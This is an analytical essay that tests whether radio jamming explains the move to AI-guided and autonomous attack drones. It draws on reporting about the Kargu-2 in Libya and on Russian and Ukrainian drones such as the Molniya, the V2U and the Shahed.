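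Distance is another reason for autonomy. Even with the 15-minute flight time and top speed of 72 kilometres an hour that Barrie and colleagues list, the Kargu could fly 18 kilometres, well beyond the 5 to 10 that STM has advertised as its range, and a drone that destroys itself does not need to fly back. Trucks retreating at 40 kilometres an hour cover 5 kilometres in seven and a half minutes, so a crew on foot could soon have had targets within the drone's flying distance but out of radio range. This explanation is inferred from the drone's specifications, but it fits attacks on a retreating army at least as well as jamming does.

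Autonomy can also protect operators, because a control unit that transmits can give away its position. Scientific American mentions this as a second advantage of autonomous munitions. In eastern Ukraine, Russian-backed forces located Ukrainian drone control stations by intercepting their data links, and in Libya Haftar's forces threatened the stations that controlled the Bayraktars. A Kargu-2 crew works within a few kilometres of the enemy, so it has reason to avoid using the link even when nobody is jamming it. Electronic warfare could therefore have shaped the design without jamming being the main concern.

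Autonomy can also reduce the operators' work. According to Al-Monitor, STM advertised that up to 20 Kargu-2s could operate together, and Kallenborn doubts that people can direct large numbers of drones individually. Software that flies and aims the drone also makes it easier for a new crew to use. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports this advantage in Ukraine, and it could have mattered in Libya, where Turkey was training and advising government forces. But reducing work explains automatic flight and target tracking better than it explains attacks without a link to an operator, since one person could still approve each strike for a group of drones.

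Finally, autonomy helps to sell drones. UNIDIR warned that contractors' grand claims about artificial intelligence are often no more credible than a bad actor's assurances of human control. STM was new to this market in 2017, and machine learning made a small quadcopter sound advanced whether or not it worked well. The sales explanation overlaps with the jamming one, because a maker would advertise an autonomous mode to customers worried about jamming.

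## Whether Ukraine bears the argument out

The evidence of jamming in Libya is thin, and most of it concerns the side that flew the Kargu-2. The war in Ukraine is a much better test, because both armies jam drones almost constantly and Ukraine alone built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. If jamming pushes armies towards drones that choose their own targets, it should have done so in Ukraine.

People who make the jamming argument about Ukraine seem to have drawn it from the fighting there rather than from Libya. IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026) attributes it to Ukrainian technologists who faced a larger army and increasingly sophisticated jamming, and who concluded as early as 2023 that autonomy could win the war. Kateryna Bondar makes a similar case in a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American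 manufacturers. Neither argument depends on the Kargu-2 as a precedent, so Ukraine is a fairly independent test of the reasoning.

### Jamming at the front

Bondar describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around the valuable vehicle or gun they protect, much like the jammer beside the target in the earlier example. Larger equipment with its own generators covers far wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

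Terminal guidance can now take over well outside these bubbles. Bondar says target recognition software used to work from about 300 metres, which is roughly where the jamming starts. By early 2025 it averaged 1 kilometre in combat, so a drone could lock on about 700 metres before entering the bubble.

### Finding the way and holding a target

Some drones use their software mainly to navigate without satellites. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. They navigate by camera and stored maps, as KERKES does, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 points. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route this way. According to Bondar, people still mostly steer the final approach.

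Ukraine's defence ministry has described a system that does more. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), operators fly the drones to a target area, where onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting". This wording is about as unclear as the UN Panel's on Libya, since "targeting" can mean choosing a target or aiming at one a person has chosen. The ministry cites dense air defences and the jamming of satellite navigation as reasons for the system.

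Terminal guidance is the best-established use of AI in attack drones. Once a pilot has locked on to a target, the Ukrainian VGI-9 system can steer a drone into a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law does much the same for about $50 to $100. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, is harder to classify because its software also detects targets automatically, and its maker is working towards drones that search an area by themselves.

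Russia has built terminal guidance into the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* calls the guidance "a pragmatic response to EW" (electronic warfare) and reports that all mass-produced versions have basic AI functions. According to the study, the software tracks a moving, high-contrast shape without identifying whether it is a tank. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025 alone. The Molniya is the clearest support in Ukraine for the jamming argument, although in the study's account a person still has to choose its target.

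### Drones that choose

The best-documented case of a drone making the final choice is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, describes what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of the Molniya drone used in the attack and of other Molniyas. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and about six flew together without transmitting any radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of the terrain. They said the code also showed which kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise. They believe someone programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software picked something to hit, such as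 a propane tank.

This is far better evidence than anything from Libya. Kallenborn's test of whether a drone could receive commands can be applied here, unlike in the Kargu-2's case. But the findings come from Ukrainian officials, who have a stake in the story. The New York Times photographed the computers in two such drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

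The software's choice was also narrow, because a person had already picked the petrol station. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone crashed into a wall and the debris killed the three people, so the drone doesn't seem to have targeted them.

The V2U, another Russian drone, appears to be more autonomous. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it searching as far as 60 kilometres behind the front for vehicles that match stored images. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, according to CSIS, which concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

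CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision, but V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The later version of the V2U is better evidence of autonomous target selection.

The main Ukrainian account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, who said a Ukrainian unit near Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters that cut their links and attacked whatever they found in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to Glavnoe.in.ua, Kokhanovskyy said piloted drones later showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". He was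 not there, and said his side never used the method more widely. Small Wars Journal wrote that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, though newspapers had made much the same claim about the Kargu-2 five years earlier.

Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea, Meduza reports.

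### How common each kind is

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the number it built that year. The share has probably grown a lot since then, but pilots still fly most drones. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, published in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, Valle (2026) reports that people fly the drones by hand and neural networks steer the last stretch. He adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions.

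Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews in spring 2026 and found that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. That is hard to reconcile with the V2Us from late 2025. One interviewee, a Ukrainian drone developer who goes by "Walrus", said that both sides already had the capability but that it was "not widely employed", which seems more accurate. According to Small Wars Journal, flying without a constant live link has become fairly common, but this includes every drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose.

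After years of heavy jamming, terminal guidance is in mass production, but autonomous target selection is still rare, if more common than in 2024. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous target selection in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will lead autonomous systems to replace human targeting completely, which could happen but is a forecast.

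### How much terminal guidance helps

The most often quoted figures come from Bondar, who writes that autonomous navigation, in which she includes steering the final approach, raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She doesn't say how this was measured. The figures come from her interviews, and several people from Ukrainian military organisations and from companies that sell these systems agreed that they were right. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* notes that Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government on defence and innovation. Her study is nevertheless fairly cautious about autonomy in general and says that the technology is not ready for fully autonomous missions.

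The numbers are also rough. Bondar says attacks become three to four times as likely to succeed, which is correct only if the starting success rate is 20 percent. From 10 percent, the increase would be seven- to eightfold. A success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" instead of hitting a particular point on the target.

Jamming explains only part of the improvement from terminal guidance. Bondar blames misses on pilot error, jamming, hills and buildings that block the signal, and moving targets. The video can also lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres. Terminal guidance helps with all of these problems.

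Pilots told Bondar that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Reaching 70 or 80 percent would multiply a skilled pilot's success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the larger gain for ordinary pilots therefore probably comes from replacing skill rather than from defeating jamming.

Jamming also makes success hardest to measure where targeting software should matter most. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, had sold over 15,000 units of its targeting software by late 2024. Its chief operating officer said it could not always confirm hits visually because of the electronic warfare around valuable targets, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

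Better figures would come from sending the same pilots against similar targets with and without the software. Individual accounts support a benefit. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot describes a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and says his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance. I would trust Bondar's figures as evidence that the software helps, but not as a measure of how much.

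### Links that survive

The main objection to the jamming argument is that an army can protect the link between drone and operator instead of doing without it. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both done this on a large scale. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal to jam, and Russia has produced these in large numbers. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that he expected fibre-optic drones to become more common, and called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech".

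Radios have improved too. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated them, but its next model resisted jamming better. Another American company, Shield AI, supplied reconnaissance drones in 2024 that changed frequencies and used stronger links instead of full autonomy. With added software for flying without GPS, they later got through a test against seven powerful jammers. Even VGI-9 has a mode that keeps the pilot in charge, in which the drone holds its height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot can control it again.

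The usual reply is that these solutions have limits, but those limits are again a better argument for terminal guidance than for autonomous target selection. Cable adds weight, which reduces the drone's range and the explosives it can carry, and CSIS says the Molniya gets similar protection from jamming without that loss. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres. Enemies also learn to jam new radio links. Even beyond the reach of any link, a drone needs only coordinates and good navigation to hit a fixed target such as a refinery. The case for autonomous target selection is strongest for vehicles far behind the front, which the V2U hunts.

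### The Shahed

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia also builds as the Geran, first flew preset routes to fixed targets. It had no data link to jam, but Russia later added one. Safronov (2026) explains in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* that operators in Russia use the link to look for targets and steer the drone. The radios form a mesh network, in which devices pass the signal along and can use another path if one fails. Russia accepted greater vulnerability to jamming so that a person could find targets and change the drone's course, which the preset version could not do. If the simple version of the jamming argument were right, Russia would not have added the link.

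Ukraine then tried to jam the link. By early November 2026 it had installed jamming equipment at hundreds of sites across Kyiv within a few weeks. According to Serhii Flash, a radio expert, this forced Russia to pause, upgrade its Shaheds and look for other technical solutions. Flash advises Ukraine's president, whose government built the system, so he may overstate its success.

One month later, on 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia began developing these systems in 2023, long before Kyiv set up its jammers, so the timing of the strike is weak evidence for the jamming argument. "Autonomous guidance" may also mean only that the drones navigated without satellites. Kryzhanivska says that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but the drones over Kyiv may not have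 done so.

### Reasons other than jamming

Ukraine has too few soldiers, and Bondar describes removing them from direct combat as its military's central goal. She reports that training on the autonomous functions takes only 30 minutes to a day. Walrus also expects one operator to control attacks on several targets at once. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists getting around jamming alongside relying less on operators, identifying targets better and making decisions faster.

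Russia's Rubicon drone unit has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority, and autonomous drones would let those operators launch from farther away. Cost matters as well, since Bondar says that one or two drones with this software can do the work of eight or nine without it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computers found in Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars and that Russia can get them through resale markets.

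Distance is a reason for autonomy even where nobody is jamming. The Kyiv Independent says missions beyond radio range are among the most obvious uses for it, particularly on drones too cheap to carry a satellite terminal. It adds that Ukraine will not let its long-range drones select their own targets any time soon, because they spend so long flying over Russian cities.

Several of these reasons are stronger arguments for autonomous target selection than jamming is. Having to choose every target limits how many drones a pilot can handle, however good the links are. If Ukraine or Russia widely adopts autonomous target selection, the shortage of people may be as important a reason as jamming.

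### What this says about Libya in 2020

The war in Ukraine supports the jamming explanation for a Kargu-2 that could keep following a target its operator had marked, as the Molniya drone does.

Ukraine's experience is much weaker support for the claim that the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. Ukraine and Russia faced far more jamming than anyone has documented in Libya, and for years they mostly left target selection to people. As late as 2025, Bondar wrote that AI was not yet capable enough for full autonomy. The technology was also less mature in 2020. The V2U uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and, reportedly, YOLOv5 image recognition software. Neither was available during the retreat from Tripoli, though earlier versions of both were.

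None of this rules out the kind of crude attempt that UNIDIR expected. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, a Ukrainian unit tried autonomous target selection once and did not use it again, and the public heard nothing about it for about two years. A Turkish or Libyan crew could have done the same with a Kargu-2.
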